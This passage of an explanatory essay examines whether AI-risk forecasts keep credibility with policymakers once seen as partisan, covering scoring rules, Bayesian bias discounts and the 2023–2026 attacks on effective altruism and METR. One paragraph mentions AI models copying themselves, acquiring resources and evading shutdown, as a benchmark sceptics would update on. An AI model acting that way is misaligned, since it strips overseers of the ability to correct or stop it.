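# Whether forecasting of AI risk can stay credible once it is seen as partisan

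## Who forecasts AI risk, and what it means for a forecast to be politically coded

AI risk forecasting assigns probabilities to the harms that artificial intelligence may cause, from fraud and costly accidents to human extinction. It grew out of surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would match people, and scored tournaments on world affairs in which ordinary volunteers predicted rather well. People now cite these forecasts in arguments over whether governments should regulate AI, slow it down or leave it alone.

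Ezra Karger argues for publishing forecasts of AI risk because policy already relies on forecasts that nobody states. Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and runs expert panels, and he made the argument in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). People who speak at a hearing on AI assume that the danger is or is not large enough to matter, but they rarely give a figure. Published probabilities let them say how far above or below those figures their own estimates are. This works only if people on both sides accept the published figures as a starting point. Since 2023, and more sharply since September 2026, US politicians have identified parts of this forecasting work with one political side.

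### Where the numbers come from

The best-known source is Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Users enter probabilities on precisely worded questions, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It scores each user once the outcome is known. By November 2025, about 1,700 people had forecast on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), and their combined answer was 1%.

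The Forecasting Research Institute recruits its forecasters rather than letting anyone take part. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate probability forecasts in scored tournaments. Many of the panel's forecasts are conditional. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

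AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of its October 2023 survey, which went to around 20,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences and in a leading journal. Of these, 2,778 responded. The median answer to a question about the chance of extinction, or an equally bad loss of human control, was 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting, a caveat that people who quote the figure tend to omit.

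A scenario forecast is a narrative with dated events. The most widely read one is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* follows an imaginary AI company through the next few years to two alternative endings. Readers can check many of its intermediate claims as the dates pass.

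On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet on events by trading contracts that pay out if the event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar sells for 40 cents, the price implies a probability of about 40%. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026), that was Polymarket's price on October 10, 2026 for the AI company Anthropic pausing training by the end of the month.

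Forecasters also rely on measurements from two other organisations. METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete by itself, based on the time a skilled person would need, and Epoch AI tracks trends in computing power and test results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that had to predict METR's future measurements. Karger also described to Rodriguez and Harris an adversarial collaboration, a study designed and run jointly by people who disagree. The sceptics in that study put the risk from AI at 0.1%, but would raise it to 1% if an independent body such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. A political attack on METR would therefore weaken one of the few pieces of evidence that both camps in the study had agreed to accept.

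### How to score a forecast

Forecasters judge one another first by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10%, one in ten should occur. Calibration alone is a low bar, since someone who knows that a tenth of bills become law can give every bill a 10% chance and be perfectly calibrated without showing which bills are more likely to pass.

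The Brier score measures calibration and informativeness together. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all questions. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Some sites, Metaculus among them, write the formula with a minus sign so that higher is better.) Here are two imaginary forecasters on three invented questions:

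| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a company release a certain model by June? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Will a certain bill pass this year? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Will an AI system reach a set test score by December? | No | 70% | 0.49 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.18 | | 0.11 |

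A was closer on two of the three questions but has the worse score, because a confident miss carries a large penalty. If the AI system had reached the test score, A would have scored 0.05 and B 0.18. The ranking depends on a single event, which is why Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns against reading much into individual questions.

The Brier score also discourages forecasters from shading their forecasts for political reasons. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so honesty is the best strategy. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper, and the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses is also proper. A forecaster who believes 10% but announces 20% to help a cause will do worse by an average of 0.01 per question,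 on top of an unavoidable 0.09. The penalty is small enough that an outsider would need a great many scored questions to notice it, but it still affects the forecaster's public record.

### Why a forecast for 2100 escapes the test

None of this discipline applies to the forecasts that cause the most argument. jzima's question closes on January 2, 2100, long after everyone who might act on it has left office. If the answer is yes, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so a forecaster who cares only about points does best by entering a probability close to zero, whatever they believe.

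Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show which forecasts were better. If one forecaster puts the risk of extinction by then at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and humanity survives, the evidence favours the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because survival was 99% likely on the first view and 90% likely on the second. Someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally in advance should then favour the lower one by about 52 to 48.

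An obvious remedy is to score the same people on questions that resolve sooner, and forecasters do this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the forecasting group AI Digest, compares one-year predictions with what happened. Such checks are useful but limited. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group and the sceptics began about 25 percentage points apart on the risk by 2100. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring them together, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best one would be expected to close about one point of the gap. The two groups could agree on what happened over the next several years and still disagree about the end of the century.

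The combined forecasts also disagree too much for a reader to rely on a consensus. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* complains that some of them differ more than tenfold, and that no aggregate for extinction can be relied on the way its writer relies on Metaculus for elections. A policymaker who reads that the risk is 1%, or 10%, therefore cannot look up whether the number is reliable and has to judge the forecasters instead: who they are, how they came to be asked, and whether they would have reported the opposite if they had believed it.

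### Political coding, bias and credibility

A forecast is politically coded when an audience sees it as belonging to one party or political camp. This is different from bias, which is a tendency of the estimate to err in one direction, and either can occur without the other.

Forecasts can be biased without being politically coded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a talk on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before the talk. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on nearly the same question. The wording, answer format and date differed somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event, and no political party was involved.

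The AI Impacts survey is closer to the reverse case. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed it in the context of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors fund much of the research on AI risk. Critics of the movement object that it draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and threats to labour rights. Suspicion of this work did not begin on the right. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) gives good reasons to doubt that worried researchers produced the 5% by answering more often than others. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it doesn't show that 5% is correct.

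A source's credibility is how far an audience will change its beliefs because of what the source says. A more accurate source can be less credible, even when partisanship is not involved. Research by the political scientist Philip Tetlock showed that pooled forecasts could beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Yet Karger thinks a policymaker will find it easier to rely on an analyst who explains the mechanism than on a "black box number" from people recruited online.

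Political coding affects a forecast's credibility first and may later affect its accuracy. Metaculus explains that a crowd's errors cancel out provided the whole group is not biased in the same way. If members of one party come to see forecasting as something the other side does and stay away, that condition becomes harder to meet, and a suspicion of bias that was false at first becomes more likely to be true.

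### Three routes to a political label

Funding and staff are the easiest sources of political coding to document. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism (it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025), has paid for much of the field. Its *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2024) records a grant of $2.75 million to the forecasting platform Metaculus, after earlier grants of $3 million and $5.5 million. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* records about $6.3 million to the institute for work meant to improve public policy and reduce existential risk, and its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a further $1.07 million for the institute's expert panel. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Among the people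 behind *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND, and Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Readers can find reasons both to trust the work and to suspect it in these backgrounds.

In response to the charge that it tries to please funders, AI Impacts says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to bend its results. It adds that much of the money goes to paying respondents, so that people unconcerned about AI risk answer too. This is a fair defence against the charge of manipulating results, but it will do little to reassure readers who worry that the money is easy to find because the donors already hold a view.

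Ownership and advisory ties can also associate forecasting with the political right. Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, advised Kalshi until they split (Gouker 2026, *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights*).

Forecasts can also become politically coded through quotation, which forecasters have little control over. The expert panel put the risk at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A senator who wants AI companies to be licensed will quote the 10%, an opponent will quote the 2%, and neither has much reason to mention the condition attached. Once one party's speakers use a figure regularly, it starts to work as a party cue, meaning that supporters use it to identify their side's position.

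The last way a forecast can become politically coded is through the policy it seems to support. A high probability of catastrophe sounds like an argument for slowing down AI development, and President Trump has opposed slowing down for fear that China would gain an advantage, so a high number sounds like opposition to the president. The inference is weak, because someone who believes in a 10% risk might want to halt development, or might want the United States to get there first and with more care than its rivals. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their scenario was not a recommendation and that they aimed for predictive accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute followed its survey on catastrophes with one on benefits, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which is some evidence that its choice of questions is not one-sided. Neither step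 solves the problem. Forecasters can find new donors and hire people from the other party, but as long as a high number looks like support for regulation, only a different number would change the policy their forecast seems to support.

### Whose trust is at stake

The relevant policymakers are legislators, their staff, ministers and agency officials. Their trust may differ from the public's. Worry about AI crosses party lines among voters. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of US adults hold that view, while the president resists a slowdown. A Republican legislator answers to both the voters and the president, and may treat as hostile a forecast that many Republican voters would find unremarkable.

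Policymakers also differ in how they use forecasts. A legislator uses a forecast largely in public, to justify a vote, and suffers politically for citing the wrong side's source. An agency official may need it for a decision that gets little public attention. According to Metaculus' *White Hat Forecasting Challenge FAQ*, the Virginia Department of Health worked with the platform on a year-long tournament during the COVID-19 epidemic, when it had to set levels of staffing, testing and genomic sequencing. Karger's remark about black-box numbers suggests that such officials want reasons as well as probabilities, but it is one forecaster's impression, and it concerns opacity rather than partisanship.

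No study has directly tested how much a forecast of AI risk will still move policymakers who have come to see it as the other side's, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence. Economic theory can be used to estimate how much a suspected bias should discount a report. The public record since 2023 shows who attached which label to whom. Polls cover the public and, more thinly, lawmakers. Experimenters have given expert sources a political label and measured the change in trust, mostly among ordinary citizens. Climate assessment and official economic forecasting provide evidence on real policymakers under partisan pressure, but on a different subject and without a control group. Prediction markets add forecasts from people with money at risk, and the AI forecasters have a short record of their own.

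## In theory: how suspected bias changes what a forecast is worth

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses a high risk, and a forecasting group reports that the risk is high. How far the legislator's belief should move depends on how well the group can tell high risk from low and on whether it would have reported "high" whatever the evidence. A source's suspected lean is the conclusion its audience thinks it would report regardless of the evidence.

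### The discount

Say that an honest source reports "high" with probability *s* if the risk is high and with probability *f* if it is low. The legislator gives probability *b* that the source would report "high" in either case. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, works with odds. Multiply the odds before the report by the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if the risk is high than if it is low:

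likelihood ratio = [*b* + (1 − *b*)*s*] / [*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Let *s* be 0.8 and *f* be 0.1. A prior belief of 5% means odds of 5 to 95.

| Suspicion before the report (*b*) | Likelihood ratio of "high" | Belief that risk is high, after the report | Suspicion after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 30% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 19% | 45% |
| 20% | 3.0 | 14% | 65% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8% | 88% |
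| 90% | 1.1 | 5% | 99% |

Even a 10% suspicion of bias removes nearly half of the report's effect. Suppose legislators in two parties both start at 5%, but one party trusts the forecasters completely and the other gives even odds that they are biased. A single "high" report raises the first party's estimate to 30% and the second's to only 8%. Both parties have reasoned correctly and differ only in how much they trusted the source beforehand. The report also widens that difference in trust. Someone who starts at 5% expects an honest source to report "high" only 13.5% of the time and a biased one to do so always, so the report makes the doubters more suspicious.

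More accurate forecasting helps only a little. If a source is never wrong, *s* is 1 and *f* is 0, and the ratio becomes 1/*b*. With *b* at 50%, the ratio is 2, which raises the doubters' belief to 9.5% instead of 8%. Cutting their suspicion to 20% would raise it to 14% with no gain in accuracy.

The loss can also be sudden, because people often act only once their belief passes some threshold. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, imagine a head of state who commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest. The firm starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the economy is good, and will invest heavily only at 75% or more. If the bank has a two-thirds chance of resisting political pressure, a fully accurate study can just bring the firm to 75%. If the chance is any lower, no study can, and the firm makes only the small investment it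 would have made without a report. In the AI example, a "high" report will persuade a legislator who would vote for regulation at 10% as long as *b* is below about 35%. Above that, the report won't change the legislator's vote.

Moderate suspicion can also help readers by pushing a source to disclose more, provided that readers can see how it designed the study. In the same example, when nobody doubts the bank, the head of state does best with a vague study, and the firm gains nothing from reading it. When the firm doubts the bank, only a fully accurate study will persuade it, so it ends up better informed.

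### Reports against the suspected lean

If the same group instead reports "low", it must be honest, because a biased source would never do so. The likelihood ratio is (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) / [(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]. The (1 − *b*) cancels, leaving 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so everyone's belief falls from 5% to about 1%, whatever they thought of the forecasters. A report that goes against the suspected bias therefore counts as much as one from a source known to be honest. It also clears the source of suspicion, so if the group reports "high" on a later question, the former doubters will give that report the full ratio of 8.

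The political scientist Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker may prefer to hear from sources that share the decision maker's inclination, even when biased advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy, arguing that when an adviser who usually favours a proposal warns against it, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser's warning could not convey.

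The arithmetic above doesn't quite explain that last claim, because it makes a biased source's surprising report only as strong as an honest source's. The report becomes stronger if the biased source demands more evidence for the unwelcome conclusion instead of ignoring evidence altogether. If a group inclined to worry reports "low" 60% of the time when the risk is low and only 5% of the time when it is high, its "low" report has a likelihood ratio of about 0.08. That lowers a reader's belief that the risk is high from 5% to under half a percent. By the same logic, a sceptical legislator would find a high estimate most persuasive from a group that the legislator expects to play the danger down.

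Leaders also choose whom to consult. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader's choice between a politically aligned adviser who knows less and a better informed one with more bias. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser. Expertise can therefore keep a leader listening despite some political difference, but only up to a point.

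### What a strategic source would do

A biased source that always reports "high" is easy to catch, so a clever one would sometimes report something else. Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", meaning messages that carry no direct penalty and bind nobody. Unscored forecasts for 2100 fit this description well.

The founding paper, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), models an informed sender and a receiver whose aims differ somewhat, and shows that the sender will reveal only which range the truth lies in. In a textbook case of the model, the right strictness of regulation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, only the forecaster knows it, and everyone knows that the forecaster wants rules 0.1 stricter than the legislator does. If each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rules and the rules it wants, the most the legislator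 can learn is whether the right level is above or below 0.3. If the forecaster wants rules stricter by 0.25 or more, the legislator can learn nothing. A suspicious reader may therefore be right to treat a precise figure such as 10% as meaning only "fairly high".

A source that expects to be consulted again has a reason to be honest. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, found that someone becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information. But the same paper describes when a source benefits from exploiting its reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study the handling of secret intelligence sources, note that in such models a source typically builds trust early and exploits it later. A partisan forecaster could earn an excellent record on smaller questions, such as those about next year's AI models, and then use it to mislead people on the question that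 matters most, extinction.

A report against a source's suspected lean is less reassuring if a biased source might imitate an unbiased one. Suppose a reader gives even odds that a source is biased toward high risk, and thinks a biased source that saw evidence of low risk would report it honestly half the time. A "low" report then cuts the reader's suspicion from 50% to 33%, whereas it would remove the suspicion entirely if a biased source never reported low risk. If the reader thinks a biased source would always report honestly on questions of this size, the suspicion stays at 50%.

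*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a good adviser, who shares the decision maker's aims, and a bad one, who always wants the same decision. Giving the advice that the bad adviser favours lowers an adviser's reputation even when the advice turns out to be right. With the earlier numbers and *b* at 50%, a "high" report raises suspicion to 56% if the event follows and to 91% if it doesn't. Ten "high" reports in a row, all proved correct, would raise it to 90%, because an honest source that catches eight events in ten would probably have missed one or two by then. A record of correct warnings is therefore poor evidence against the charge of always warning, and correct reassurances are much better evidence.

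Morris showed that an honest adviser who wants decision makers to listen in future has a reason to hold back a sincere "high" report to avoid looking partisan. Once decision makers expect this, "low" reports lose value too. If future decisions matter enough to the adviser compared with the present one, the reports convey no information, even though adviser and decision maker want the same thing. Being seen as partisan could therefore damage AI risk forecasts even if no forecaster is biased toward alarm, because those who believe the risk is high might publish lower numbers to keep Republican readers.

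In Morris's model, the decision maker cannot promise to reward advisers for being right, and Morris notes that the model fits public debate best. Forecasting tournaments and platforms do reward accuracy, which is a strong protection against dishonesty on questions that resolve within a year or two. Nobody is scoring forecasts about the end of the century, so readers have to assume that people who were honest on scored questions are honest on these too.

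### Where the suspicion comes from

Two people can follow the same forecasting group for years and still hold very different values of *b*. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) offer an explanation in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*. People learn which sources to trust by checking them against their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. If that reasoning is weak, even a slight bias in it can produce large differences in trust.

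Suppose accuracy is measured as a correlation with the truth, where 1 is perfect, and a reader's own thinking about AI has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with the party line. The reader knows this thinking is weak, so they estimate a source's accuracy by dividing its correlation with their thinking by 0.1. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.08 with the reader's thinking, and the reader correctly infers 0.8. A partisan source on the reader's side, with an accuracy of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 with the party line, has a correlation of 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 with the reader's thinking. The reader therefore estimates its accuracy at 0.9 and prefers it to the more accurate neutral source. If the source were equally partisan for the other side, the reader would estimate its accuracy at only 0.1.

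Gentzkow and colleagues found that reading a wide range of sources may not fix this and can make it worse. The effect is strongest when people can check little for themselves, and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is one of the hardest things to check.

### The identity account

The readers considered so far only want to know the truth. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) describes how, once a factual belief has become a sign of membership in a group, people unknowingly give evidence more or less weight according to whether accepting it would put them at odds with the group. In terms of the model, the likelihood ratio then depends on which conclusion the report supports, and no longer on *s*, *f* and *b*.

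In an experiment on global warming, nuclear waste and gun control, Kahan and two colleagues described a highly credentialed scientist to members of the public. Half the participants read that the scientist considered the risk high, and half read that the scientist considered it low. Participants tended to regard the scientist as an expert when that position was common among people who shared their cultural outlook.

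Kahan argues that such behaviour can be rational for an ordinary citizen. One person's opinion about climate change has no meaningful effect on the climate or on policy, but a person with the wrong opinion can lose friends. He concludes that opposed groups will not converge however much valid evidence they receive, unless something changes what they have at stake. In a related study, people with strong pro-market views rated the evidence for global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological response that would not require restricting business. A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that the reading made climate scientists look less like campaigners for regulation, which would lower *b*.

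### What would tell the two accounts apart

That reply is hard to rule out. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most findings fit both accounts, because someone who rejects a report may be defending a belief or may simply distrust whoever wrote it. A widening gap between the parties doesn't show which account is right. Kahan himself gives an example in which a Democrat and a Republican both treat a climate study as multiplying the odds by 3. The Democrat goes from 33% to 60% and the Republican from 1% to 3%, so a pollster who counts believers will find the parties further apart.

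Readers who move away from a report's conclusion may still be reasoning soundly. In the simple model, the likelihood ratio never drops below 1, so suspicion alone can make a "high" report uninformative but cannot make it lower a reader's estimate of the risk. Under richer assumptions, a report can move rational readers away from its conclusion. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes scenarios in which rational voters think better of a candidate after hearing something negative.

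The accounts do part ways on what would restore trust:

| Event | If readers discount for suspected bias | If readers protect their group's position |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted source reports "low" to readers whose group is worried about AI | Their belief falls | They start to doubt the source |
| A suspected source reports "low", then "high" on another question, to readers whose group is sceptical | They give the "high" report more weight than they would have before | They welcome the first report and reject the second |
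| A source builds a long, accurate record on scored questions | Trust rises, mostly because of correct reports against the suspected lean | Trust changes little while the issue marks group membership |
| People come to associate a high estimate with a policy the sceptical group likes | Trust rises only if the source's motives now look different | The sceptical group accepts the estimate more readily |

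If sceptics trust a source more after it surprises them with a "low" report, that result fits both accounts. The useful test is how the same people respond to the next "high" report. The remedies also differ. Distrustful readers need evidence from people they already find credible, or a reason to think better of the forecasters. Readers who are protecting an identity need the conclusion to stop threatening it, and forecasters can do little about that.

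Among policymakers, Kahan's identity account should describe legislators better than officials. Legislators cite forecasts in front of the group whose approval is at stake, while officials use them out of public view and bear the consequences of a wrong one.

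## The public record: how AI risk forecasters came to be identified with one side

In 2023 a US legislator could cite a warning about AI without signalling support for a party. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. Mitt Romney, also a Republican, said that testimony from a researcher at the think tank RAND and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". A Politico article of October 13, 2023, reported both details and did much to make such warnings a partisan signal, although the critics of AI risk work it quoted were not Republicans.

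### 2023 to 2025: the complaint changes hands

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Horizon placed fellows with both Democratic and Republican senators. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more than $15 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

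The objections came mostly from academics who study the harms of existing AI. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that a focus on extinction would lead to the wrong policies, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. In a 2022 document that Bordelon had found, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also welcomed ideological diversity.

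President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October, and in December Politico reported that RAND had helped write it. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) spread the story. According to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, some RAND staff worried that RAND had become a vehicle for the ideas of effective altruism. The Senate Commerce Committee later published a letter to RAND charging that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress.

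By April 2024 conservatives were using the same facts for a different purpose. The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, wrote that groups funded by Open Philanthropy were building "a pipeline into the Biden administration" for effective altruists. Its complaint was that the network served an ideology of central control, whereas Raji had complained that it served large companies. The funding had hardly changed in six months, but critics could now point to a Democratic president's policy and name a party the work had helped.

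Former officials dispute this reading. Buchanan, who worked on AI in the Biden White House, told the Washington Examiner that both Biden and Trump had used the same legal authority to bring in AI experts (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*).

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Americans' distrust of AI came from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. Her map covers hundreds of organisations, and she attributes much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, along with Jaan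 Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried.

The map shows who funded whom, but Sacks also used it to explain what the public believes, which it can't establish. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's spending. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better point when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the concerns the donors have paid to publicise. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that leaders in both parties shared its view of the risks and that it supported nonpartisan work.

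### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic around September 8, 2026 and accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives". Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days. Most were Democrats, according to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence.

Critics alleged almost as quickly that the episode was planned. Parker Thayer, a researcher who follows nonprofit funding, noted that well-known "AI doomers" had shared Coxon's posts within minutes. He called the episode the start of a public relations operation to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, replied that someone had long been preparing for a "psy op". Sacks called the resignation "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for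 major players*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the critics a more specific target when he proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and gave as an example METR, whose measurements of AI systems many forecasters use.

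On September 14 President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Within about a day a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collects similar remarks by Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and his under secretary Emil Michael, who called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous".

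METR received much of the criticism. Kevin Bass, a commentator on X, called for a congressional investigation. Eagleman (2026), in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*, described METR as "far-left". The Washington Examiner published Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared METR and its allies to the researchers who study online disinformation, a field that many conservatives hold responsible for censoring them. The comparison let readers extend an old and strongly held grievance to people they had never heard of. The leading example was Aviv Ovadya, who had advised a grant programme at OpenAI and in 2021 had suggested ways for Facebook to limit the reach of Trump's account.

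These attacks mainly targeted effective altruism, its donors and METR, rather than Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. Anyone who wants to apply the record to those two has to argue from the funding and staff they share with the targets.

### Who was behind the attacks

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to measure the campaign by using AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the narrative and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", as well as criticism of METR. Others were less personal, such as the argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time and rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

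Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping set of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry. He names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the advocacy group Leading the Future, which the firm helps fund. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

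Johnston is himself partisan in this dispute. He thinks AI needs regulating, and he designed his searches to find attacks on AI safety advocates, so he has no matching count of posts from the advocates' side. The timing of the hostile posts is weak evidence of coordination, because people had viewed Coxon's thread 173 million times by late September, and a story of that size would set off a burst of hostile posts anyway. Thayer's observation about the first minutes of the thread is also weak evidence, since people who agree and follow one another will share the same post quickly without a plan. Johnston's evidence does support a narrower claim, that several of the loudest voices had money or office at stake. He also concedes that well-funded groups are working hard to publicise AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism.

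### The money

The critics are largely right that the same donors keep appearing. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, then worth about $500 million, to his charity, which the Washington Examiner reported he did to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Bass (2026) argues that the transfer made the problem worse. By his figures, the stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion and made up most of the charity's portfolio, so the groups that depend on its grants have an interest in Anthropic's success.

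METR replies that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded by donations, including a large early grant through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR also bars donations from employees of the leading AI companies. That rule is fairly new, since METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, had earlier written that METR was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

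Free tokens and indirect funding complicate the reply. METR accepts large amounts of tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, without paying for them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, estimates that they are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had paid for. Gyges suspects that the donor always meant the money for METR, but admits to having no proof. METR also names the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders, and Tallinn, who partly finances that fund, is an investor in Anthropic.

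The forecasters have a more direct link to this money than METR does. Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars directly to both Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. Their conflict of interest is less serious because inspecting Anthropic isn't their job, but a legislator who objects to METR because of its donors has no reason to exempt the forecasters.

### The people

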